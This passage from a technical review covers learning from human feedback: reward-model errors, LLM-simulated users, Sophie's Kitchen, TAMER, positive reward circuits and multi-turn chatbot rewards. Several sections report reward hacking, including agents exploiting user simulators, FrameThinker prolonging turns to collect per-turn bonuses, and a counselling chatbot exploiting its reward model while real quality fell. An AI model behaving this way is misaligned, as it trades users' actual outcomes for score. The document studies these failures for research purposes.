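The reward model was worse at identifying failures than successes. In the 2,096 calls where the system relied on the model's prediction, it identified nearly all the successes but only 52% of the 204 failures, so nearly a hundred failed calls were rewarded as successes. Its overall accuracy was about 95%, but always predicting success would have been right 90% of the time. As the policy improved, failures became rarer and the model had fewer to learn from.

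The noise term helps with random carelessness, but not with errors that many callers make. If callers regularly forget to ask for the address but still report success, the model learns to treat these calls as successful. The test would not reveal this, because it used the same kind of rating.

### Language models as simulated users

Developers now use language models to play the user when they test and train AI agents. In τ-bench, a common test, a language model plays an airline or shop customer, and a program checks whether the agent leaves the database in the correct state. That check is similar to NJFun's reward for searching with the right three facts.

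In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. The simulated customers gave their details early, stayed polite and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Schatzmann and colleagues had found that much simpler simulators were also too cooperative.

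More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models built to imitate users or characters produced lower success rates than humans did, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions. Telling a simulator about the known differences between simulators and people made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial.

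GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's human-likeness too generously, scoring the same conversations higher than the human participants did by more than half the length of the scale. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded. A developer who used its ratings as a reward would be training the system on a view of the experience that users did not share.

The automatic check agreed poorly with people too. Participants considered 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because the check can reject a valid alternative solution and a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong booking. The participants were also playing a role, so they had less at stake than real travelers.

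*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the error in simulated success rates varied, so developers can't correct it by subtracting a constant. The researchers chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent had succeeded with simulated users between 0% and 100% of the time, averaging 50%. The average with American participants was similar, at 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers ran each task only five times with simulated users, and a success rate of 0% can't fall any lower when the task is repeated.

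The errors also differed between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, changing the model that simulated the user moved the agent's score by up to 9 points.

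### Training agents on simulated users

Training on an unrealistic simulator is riskier than testing on one, because the agent can learn to depend on the simulator's unrealistic behavior. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". An agent trained with a simulator that gave less varied replies earned higher rewards sooner than one trained with more varied replies. When a different model played the user, the first agent's performance got worse as training continued, while the second held up better. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained the simulator on messages from human users so that the assistant would encounter more varied wording and intentions.

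In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with users who supplied every detail lost about 11 percentage points when the simulated user began leaving details out. Agents trained with the less forthcoming users also did well with users who gave every detail. Similarly, in Schatzmann and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on better simulators still worked on the crude one. Some of the 2026 results come from single training runs.

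Newer simulators imitate difficult users. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one on 13 categories of realistic behaviour, which raised its score for resemblance to human users from 73.9 to 80.2. Two other quality measures improved slightly. The simulator still cooperated in scenarios that did not call for difficult behaviour.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) presents a method of searching for programs that give simulated users varied, human-like personalities without changing the task. Judges who did not know which users were simulated took these simulated users for human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as ordinary simulators. When tested with live users, agents trained on them had 23% higher task success than the default baselines.

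## Sophie's Kitchen: what people do with a reward button

NJFun calculated its own rewards, and Cobot's designers could only guess what users meant by the rewards they gave. In 2006, Thomaz and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had people train a robot with a reward signal and recorded how they used it.

### Baking a cake with a slider

The robot, Sophie, was a character in a computer game. It stood in a kitchen between a shelf, a table and an oven, and had to learn to bake a cake from flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It could turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), the thesis that grew out of this work, gives a recipe of 28 actions, which appears to be its shortest. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward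 of −1.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-term value of each action in each state. After every action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action now available:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state and α, the learning rate, was 0.3. The discount factor γ was 0.75, so a reward of 1 for the last of 28 actions is worth about 0.0004 at the first action. Rewards for earlier actions therefore mattered a great deal.

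Trainers gave rewards with the mouse, dragging up to make a green bar or down to make a red one, for any value from −1 to 1. The game did not pause while they decided. They could also click on an object to make the reward about that object. The learning algorithm treated these rewards like any others, but the researchers had included the option to see what people were trying to communicate.

Eighteen people took part and were paid $5 to $10, depending on how well the robot, Sophie, baked alone afterwards. The instructions described the messages as feedback and explained that participants could not tell Sophie what to do. All but one taught Sophie the task.

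### Rewards for the next action

Many people still used the slider to tell Sophie what to do. An object reward meant as feedback should concern the object the robot has just used, but eight of the 18 trainers gave fewer than half of their object rewards to that object.

Thomaz and colleagues also looked at a case with little ambiguity. When Sophie faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or empty tray there at least once. The robot had done nothing useful with either, so the trainers probably meant "pick this up". In interviews, many said they had used object rewards to point out what the robot should use next, though others said they had not understood what these rewards did.

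In standard reinforcement learning, a reward always applies to something that has already happened. If Sophie has just turned to the shelf and the trainer rewards the bowl as a hint about what to do next, Q-learning raises the value of turning to the shelf and learns nothing about the bowl. If Sophie then picks up the eggs, the trainer doesn't know why the hint failed.

### Mostly praise

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counted against the researchers' first suspicion, that Sophie was earning more praise because she was getting better.

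They suggested that people were encouraging the robot as they would a person, or that people gave up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent that receives a negative reward changes a number in a table and carries on, which can look like ignoring the trainer. The first explanation has some support. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), positive and negative rewards became more even in a later version of the game, where players could also direct a reward at the robot itself.

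A reinforcement learning algorithm treats a reward of 0.5 as evidence that the last action was worth 0.5, even if the trainer meant it as encouragement. When trainers give more praise than criticism, the learner can also collect more reward by continuing than by finishing the task. For this reason, TAMER's designers later considered carefully how far ahead their system should count rewards.

### Trainers who learned about the learner

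People gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall during training, because users had rewarded Cobot less and less. Many trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even when the robot showed no immediate response. Several described Sophie as improving in sudden stages. Q-learning looks this way to an observer because most of what the robot has learned becomes visible only when it starts the task again.

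Many trainers tried object rewards early on but used them much less by the last quarter of training, because they had correctly noticed that these rewards had the same effect as ordinary ones.

A standard reward function always gives the same reward for the same action in the same state, but these trainers changed how they gave rewards as their idea of the robot changed. The timing of their rewards also suited the algorithm poorly, because it benefits most from early rewards. Sophie's trainers had a clear goal, a payment that depended on it and only one session in which to lose interest, which helps explain the contrast with Cobot.

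Eighteen people are enough to show that these habits exist but not how common they are. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analyses cover only 13 people. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, and some may have worked out the algorithm faster than most people would. The option of clicking on an object may have encouraged people to give hints. A kitchen with five objects is also a toy task, in which the trainer can always see what should come next. In a harder task, people might have less guidance to give, or want to give more.

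### A separate button for hints, and an undo

Thomaz then changed the robot to suit its trainers. In one version, right-clicking an object told the robot to use it next, and the robot chose an action involving that object if it could. Players understood this signal without special training. With it, Sophie learned in fewer actions and attempts, failed less often and spent less time in irrelevant states. In another version, the robot looked back and forth between the objects it was considering before it acted. People then gave more guidance when it had many options and less when it had few.

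Another change concerned punishment. Praise tells a learner that its action was right, but Thomaz argued that a scolding also contains a request to put things right. If the last reward was below −0.25, the new robot reversed its last action where possible, for instance by putting down what it had just picked up. It still updated its Q-values as before. Ninety-seven people trained either this robot or the original one online:

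| Average per training session | Original robot | Robot with undo | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% | < 0.001 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.87 | 40% | < 0.001 |
| Actions before the first cake | 208.9 | 164.9 | 21% | 0.01 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 13% | 0.01 |
| Total actions | 255.7 | 224.2 | 12% | 0.095 |

The drop in failures is large and convincing. The drop in total actions could be due to chance, especially since these tests were only for an improvement, which halves the p-value. The experiment also doesn't show that trainers meant "undo" when they punished the robot. Reversing a punished action might help a learner in this kitchen whatever its trainer meant.

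### A dog that would rather not go home

Nine years later, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested a more general explanation of such behaviour. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, they asked whether people treat a reward as an incentive, which the learner will want more of, or as a message that the action was correct. The two are usually hard to tell apart. For example, when a learner makes a single choice, a biscuit for the right answer works either way.

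They differ in a task with several steps. The researchers used a virtual garden of three by three tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are flowerbeds. Thirty-nine people recruited online saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

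Suppose a trainer rewards every correct step and punishes every wrong one. The dog can walk up, up and right for three rewards, down through the flowerbeds for two punishments, and back onto the path where it started for another reward. If the rewards outweigh the punishments, a dog that wants as much reward as possible should repeat this loop forever and never enter the house, where the rewards stop. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle.

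The trainers' responses to that loop totaled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 trainers gave it a positive total. Thirty-five also accepted the trade-off behind it, saying that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reported this experiment again, along with several new ones, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. One new experiment tested whether the scale had confused people by mixing shocks, which are natural incentives, with praise, which is a natural message. When the scale had only physical responses, such as a shock or a rub, 36 of 40 people created some positive cycle, and 35 of 40 did when it had only verbal ones.

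The next experiment tested whether trainers would correct the problem once they had seen a dog improve. Over eight game days, 37 people trained a dog that followed a script to make it appear to learn. On the last day it walked the loop, and their responses to the loop still added up to +0.67. When another 41 people first saw a dog perform perfectly for seven days, the total was about +0.19, which is not significantly different from zero. They had gradually reduced their rewards but still gave some for each correct step. This is weaker evidence for the message theory than the first result. It also shows again that people adjust feedback to what the learner already does, which is the habit the COACH algorithm was later built around.

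### Teaching learners that read messages

The strongest test used dogs that did learn from their trainers. Some maximised reward, using Q-learning or a method that planned ahead. Others treated feedback as evidence about what the trainer wanted. They considered every possible plan π for crossing the garden and updated its probability after each response:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

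Each f is the trainer's response to action a in state s. A plan becomes more probable if a trainer who had it in mind would have been likely to give that response. Praise for walking up the path makes every plan that goes up at that point more probable. The dog gains nothing by going back for the same praise, because it has already learned all it can from that praise.

Ho and colleagues ran three studies with 180 people each. The learner was a dog that sometimes explored at random, a dog that never did, or a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Nearly all kinds of learner learned to stay on the path by the tenth and final day. Only those that treated feedback as messages finished the journey consistently, while those that maximised reward moved around collecting praise.

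Trainers did not cut the rewards that learners were exploiting. In one study, they gave slightly more reward to the planning learners, which were the best at exploiting it. Simulated trainers that gave a reward only at the house and punished detours could teach every type of learner, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

These results make it hard to defend treating human feedback as an ordinary reward to be added up, but they are less conclusive about what people intend. Someone may create a loop because they think of praise as a message, or because they judge each step separately and never consider the total reward. A person might agree that a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises without foreseeing that it will walk in circles. In the first experiment, the responses of 15 people closely matched the message theory, but another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away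 from the house, which neither theory had predicted. Some of those 16 may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, before teaching the way to the house.

*Punishment*, a related study, supports the message theory more directly. Participants expected a punishment that conveyed the message but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that imposed a loss, even though a punishment without a loss could not work as an incentive.

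Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning algorithms that take account of a trainer's strategy, including what that person means by giving no feedback. Silence from a trainer who mostly praises suggests that the learner did something wrong, while silence from one who mostly scolds suggests that it did something right. A learner that counts every silence as a reward of zero treats the two cases the same.

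### What a choice between two answers can carry

Most chatbot training replaces the slider with a choice between answers. This avoids some of the problems that Sophie's trainers caused. A generous rater and a harsh one who prefer the same answer provide identical data, because only the gap between the two scores counts. Raters also can't stop giving feedback once they are satisfied, because the job requires a choice every time.

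The loop through the flowerbeds also has no equivalent when a chatbot gives one answer and the episode ends. A reward model resembles the message-reading dog in using people's choices as evidence about a hidden standard, but the policy is then trained to maximise the resulting score, like the other dogs. In a long conversation or a task with many steps, a policy that earned a score for each sign of progress could again do better by repeating progress than by finishing.

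Despite these advantages, comparisons let the person say much less. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. A rater who thinks both answers miss the point can't say what a good one would contain, and has no equivalent of pointing at the bowl. InstructGPT's contractors could give that kind of guidance only in a separate step, by writing example answers themselves.

Written critiques restore much of it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had people describe what was wrong with a model's summary of a text. A language model then used the critique to write several revised summaries, and the researchers selected the one that followed it best. Finally, they trained the model to produce the improved summary directly from the original text. Training on both critiques and comparisons worked better than training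 on either alone, which suggests that the two contain different information.

In a critique, a person can mention something missing from both answers or ask for one sentence to change while the rest stays, much as Sophie's undo reversed a single action. A critique also avoids the mistake Q-learning made with the bowl, because "mention the side effects" is plainly about the next draft.

Writing a critique takes longer than choosing between two answers, and the method works only if the model understands the critique. The person also has to know what is wrong with the answer. Some of the chatbot users Sharma and colleagues interviewed had trouble with this, and choosing between two answers may be easier for them. Other people, such as the Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study, write corrections without being asked.

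## TAMER: learning a model of the trainer's approval

Cobot and Sophie passed people's rewards straight to algorithms designed for programmed rewards. In *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), Knox and Stone (2008) instead had the agent learn to predict the trainer's reward for each action and take the action with the highest prediction. Like the PARADISE formula for telephone calls, TAMER's predictor is a reward model, but it scores single actions and keeps learning while the trainer watches.

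### The shaping problem

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, borrow the word "shaping" from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. In their version, an agent picks an action in each of a series of situations. A person who can recognise good performance watches and sometimes scores the agent's recent actions with a positive or negative number. The agent receives no other reward and has to find the best policy it can from these scores.

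TAMER was designed to reduce damaging failures during learning, such as a self-driving car hitting road barriers before it learns to avoid them. Many systems that accepted advice at the time required people to write it as code, but a TAMER trainer only has to recognise good behaviour and press a key.

Sophie's algorithm added up rewards over time and had to work out which earlier actions had led to them. Knox and Stone instead assumed that the trainer had already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. For example, someone watching Tetris can see that a piece has left an awkward gap and punish that placement without waiting for the game to end. If the trainer's signal already accounts for long-term effects, the agent only needs to choose the action that would earn the most approval now, so TAMER uses a discount factor γ of 0.

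### Predict, act and correct

The model, written Ĥ, takes a situation s and an action a and predicts the trainer's reward. In the first experiments it was a weighted sum of features:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

In Tetris, the features measured how a placement would change the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). All the weights start at zero, and the agent then repeats three steps:

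1. Predict the reward for every available action and take the action with the highest prediction.
2. Read the trainer's signal, h.
3. If h is not zero, calculate the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjust each weight: wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ.

Suppose that a placement adds one hole and changes no other feature, and that the weight for holes is −0.2. The model predicts a reward of −0.2. If the trainer sends −1, the error is −0.8, and with a step size α of 0.1 the weight falls to −0.28. The model now predicts a lower reward for every placement that would add a hole. Sophie's algorithm kept a separate number for each action in each state, so it could not generalise in this way.

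The agent never needs to try actions at random. When a trainer keeps punishing an action, the agent predicts less and less approval for it, and switches to another action once that action's predicted approval is higher. This fails only if there are good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

The agent does not update its model when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or may have left, satisfied with the result. If the agent treated silence as a reward of zero, its predictions for good actions would drift down whenever the trainer stopped praising them. However, Loftin and colleagues showed that silence from some trainers has a meaning, so ignoring it loses information. Some of Knox and Stone's later agents updated the model at every step, including when the trainer was silent.

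Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a learning method in which new signals gradually override old ones. COACH, a later method, is based on a different interpretation of such feedback.

### Sharing a late signal among recent actions

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer had time to judge each placement. Many tasks move faster. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one of them. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, but people need at least 200 milliseconds to react.

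TAMER handles the delay by dividing each signal among recent actions, according to how likely each one is to be the target. The designer chooses a probability distribution f for the trainer's delay. An action that began t₂ seconds before the key press and ended t₁ seconds before it receives

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the key press comes exactly at the end of a step, the credit is:

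| When the action happened | Share of the signal |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the key press | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

The agent then combines the features of these actions in the same proportions, predicts a reward for the mixture and corrects the weights as before. Some of the credit always goes to actions the trainer was not judging. This should matter little over many signals if the assumed delays are roughly right.

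### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science. Each had two practice runs and then trained a new agent. By their third game, these agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared them with published programs that had learned Tetris without a trainer:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed to reach the best |
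|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods, but the best of them eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER peaked low because of their simple model and its fixed step size. Most trainers also gave no more feedback after the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. These results make TAMER attractive when practice is limited, but a poor choice when a program can easily play thousands of games.

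Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents in three runs of 20 attempts each, and the first run was practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that lost a point for every time step. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over three attempts and another to do well over 20. On average, TAMER agents beat the three-attempt version throughout. They also beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts and were about level with it afterwards. The comparison probably understates the advantage of having a trainer, because it did not count the test runs needed to tune Sarsa, which took at least fifty rounds.

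The agents' performance depended on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. Knowing how to program made no visible difference, although only four of the 19 trainers lacked a background in computer science.

### Deep TAMER and the game of Bowling

A weighted sum works only if someone has chosen useful features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sum with a neural network that learned from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Its input was the two latest screen images, a total of 51,200 numbers.

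A trainer can't supply enough feedback in a few minutes to teach a network to interpret images from scratch. The researchers therefore taught one part of the network in advance to compress the images into 100 numbers, using screens from random play and no human feedback. Only a small second part learned from the trainer. The agent also stored every feedback signal, about 1,000 in a session, and learned from each one repeatedly, whereas the original TAMER used each signal once.

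Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a ten-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and by the end it had passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents outscored the person who had trained them. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the same time. Each trainer's score came from only two games, so the individual comparisons are rough, but the experiment is still good evidence that people can teach a skill beyond their own level when they find it easier to judge than to perform.

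Bowling also shows that assuming the wrong delay can hurt training. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell to give feedback, typically two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues spread each signal evenly over about four seconds, which gave more than half of the credit to actions at least two seconds old. They also tried a distribution from the 2009 TAMER paper, which gives such actions less than 2% of the credit. The eight agents trained that way scored lower.

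### Positive circuits

When programmers write the reward, they rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that researchers who used human rewards had chosen lower values without explaining why. Cobot used 0.7, Sophie used 0.75 and TAMER used 0. One system used 0.99, but it made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

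Knox and Stone attributed this to what they called a positive circuit, a loop in which the rewards outweigh the punishments. Such a loop kept the dog in Ho and colleagues' garden from going home. A learner can often find one because people reward more than they punish.

Take a goal 19 steps away, and a trainer who gives a reward of 1 for every correct step. At γ = 0.99, the whole path is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁸ = (1 − 0.99¹⁹) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 17.4

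With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that gives a reward of r per step forever is worth r / (1 − 0.99), or 100r. That is more than the path is worth if r is above 0.174. A trainer who gives a reward of 1 on one in every five steps of a loop, and nothing on the other four, averages 0.2 per step, which is enough to make the loop worth more than the path.

For other discount factors, the loop wins if it pays more than 1 − γ¹⁹ per step:

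| γ | Value of the 19-step path | A loop wins if it pays more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.999 per step |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 0.865 per step |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 0.174 per step |
| 1 | 19 | 0 per step |

At γ = 1, no reward for reaching the goal can outweigh the loop, because the loop's total reward grows without limit. At γ = 0, the agent takes a wrong step only if the model predicts more reward for that step than for the right one, and a trainer can correct this immediately.

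Knox and Stone first tested the idea on 19 reward models saved from the Mountain Car experiment. They had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the predicted rewards at different values of γ. With γ at 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. For every model, the agent still collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. However, the original trainers had taught agents with γ at 0 and might have given different rewards to a more far-sighted learner.

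The next experiment removed that doubt by having people train agents with different discount factors (γ). Forty-two people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The agent learned a TAMER reward model and used it to plan ahead, recalculating the value of every cell about 40 times per step. Its behaviour therefore closely reflected the trainer's rewards and the chosen discount factor.

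Agents reached the goal less often as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could be (p = 0.44). This fits the table, since at 0.7 a loop has to bring almost as much reward as the correct path for the agent to choose it.

The rewards from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Not all of these trainers failed, because many of their agents had a low γ, but an agent with a γ of 1 would have circled forever. Some trainers noticed the problem and adapted. Most trainers whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded, and one whose agent had a γ of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had worked. Half of the trainers who mostly punished had still created a positive circuit.

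### The cost of short-sightedness

Setting γ to 0 makes more work for the trainer, who has to teach the agent what to do in every situation. The agent learns which step to take in each cell but not that the goal is to reach the water, so it can't plan another route if something blocks its usual one.

Knox and Stone were able to keep γ high by turning the task into a continuing one. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, and the agent treated this as one more step in an endless task, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future rewards. In the 19-step example with γ at 0.99, the correct path now yields a reward of 1 per step indefinitely and is worth 100, so only a loop that yields more than 1 per step can be worth more.

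Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers. The success rate no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99, and was highest at 0.99. They describe this as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from human reward.

Far-sighted agents also coped better with changes. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the water from all ten cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at lower values. Some of the difference may have arisen because agents with different discount factors visited different cells during training.

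The remedy worked less well for agents that could not recalculate the whole grid. In larger tasks, an agent can usually plan only from its current position. Such agents took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for those that recalculated the whole grid. Knox and Stone suspect that the surplus of praise was again responsible, because familiar places had collected rewards while places the agent had not considered kept a value of zero, so the agent stayed near the familiar ones. They therefore still recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications.

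When Knox and Stone added a pit to the grid and let the task end at the goal, the agents with limited planning succeeded more often than the full planners (p = 0.04), probably because they were worse at finding the positive circuits. A better optimiser can do more harm when the reward is badly matched to the task.

### Chatbots trained one answer at a time

A chatbot trained on ratings of single answers is short-sighted in the same sense. The usual γ of 1 applies only within an answer. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that ignoring the rest of the conversation is equivalent to setting γ to 0 between turns. They call this an unexplained decision in the training of ChatGPT and similar systems. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that, under the usual formula,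 comparisons of single steps fit every discount factor equally well, so the ratings can't show which one to use.

Short-sighted training does no harm if raters already take the future into account, as Knox and Stone assumed TAMER's trainers did. Knox and colleagues extend this argument to comparisons. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. A person compares two clips of two steps each, one in which the agent walks towards the goal and one in which it walks away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but most people would prefer the one in which the agent walks towards the goal.

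People may therefore be judging how far each action falls short of the best one available. If so, the scores fitted to their choices are estimates of the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q* is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and V* is the value of acting as well as possible from the start. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. Because the scores already account for future reward, a chatbot can choose the action with the highest score, and γ makes no difference.

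With perfect scores, no loop could have a positive total. But comparisons fix only the gaps between scores, so the fitting process can raise all of them by the same amount. If a developer then adds up the scores as if they were rewards, loops with positive totals can reappear. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds with simulated preferences, comparing agents that added up the scores with agents that picked the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and in 73 of these the total for the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. A positive total kept the agents that added up scores from finishing, which was harmful when the task had a goal to reach.

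They recommend including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero from then on, which brings the scores closer to their proper level. The tests don't show how people judge chatbots. A rater who sees a single answer has to guess how the user will respond, which is harder than seeing that a robot has turned the wrong way.

### Rewards over whole conversations

Many developers now want models to plan beyond the next answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on one reply at a time tend to improve that reply at the expense of the conversation. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes methods that extend preference training to whole conversations. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), the model receives a question piece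 by piece. It earns reward for answering correctly once it has all the pieces, and for declining to answer when one is missing.

How developers count the reward determines whether a long conversation can pay better than a good one. Suppose that one chatbot solves a problem in two replies that score 1 each, while another takes ten replies that score 0.5 each:

| What the chatbot maximises | Two good replies | Ten mediocre replies |
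|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores, without discounting | 2 | 5 |
| Average score | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 point for solving the problem, with γ at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

Only the sum favours longer conversations. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes training that rewards only the outcome from training that also rewards intermediate turns. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), the reward depends on the final outcome of the conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar set-up for customer conversations, with a reward for an outcome such as a purchase and a γ below 1. Extra turns in such a system add no reward unless they make the outcome more likely, and γ makes a later reward count for less. The drawback is that the algorithm has to work out which of many replies led to the outcome.

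Rewarding each turn makes that easier but brings back the risk of a loop. *UserRL* (2025) uses simulated users and tasks that produce a reward at every turn, and one of the schemes it tests credits each turn with the discounted rewards that follow it. An early question therefore gets credit when it makes a later success possible. If every turn had a positive reward, an early question would also get credit for merely prolonging the exchange.

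In *FrameThinker* (2025), a language model responded to that kind of incentive. The model answers questions about long videos by choosing which frames to look at over several turns. When the researchers added a reward of 0.2 for every turn, the average number of turns rose to more than three, as the model learned to prolong its work instead of solving the problem. At around training step 270, the number of turns collapsed. When the researchers made the bonus conditional, training collapsed even sooner. This behaviour is close to a positive circuit, but it was unstable, unlike Knox and Stone's loops. The bonus was also programmed, so the test doesn't show that human ratings would have the same effect.

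Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling chatbot using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The chatbot gave up to four replies in each conversation with a simulated patient, and its reward was their average score, so it gained nothing by prolonging the conversation. They hoped that a reward model that could see the earlier replies would penalise repetition, but the chatbot still learned to exploit the reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising while results on a separate test of counselling quality rose and then fell. Some of the chatbot's tricks, such as asking several questions at once, also appeared in training on single replies.

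## COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner already does

TAMER predicts one approval score for each action in each situation, which makes sense if trainers have a fixed view of how good each action is. MacGlashan and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argued that trainers instead judge an action against what the learner usually does. A trainer can therefore praise a bad learner for the same action that would get a good learner scolded. The researchers tested this claim on people and built a learning algorithm around it, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

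### One step by three different dogs

Earlier studies had found only hints of policy-dependent feedback. Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, but people also do that when they are tired or bored. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would praise a step in one case and punish the same step in another, which tiredness would not explain.

People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

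Each person watched three walks and responded to every step on a scale from −50 to 50, with labels for shocks, scolding, praise and treats. On the first two walks the dog behaved as described. On the third, every dog took the alright dog's detour. The first step of that walk was therefore identical for everyone:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
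| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
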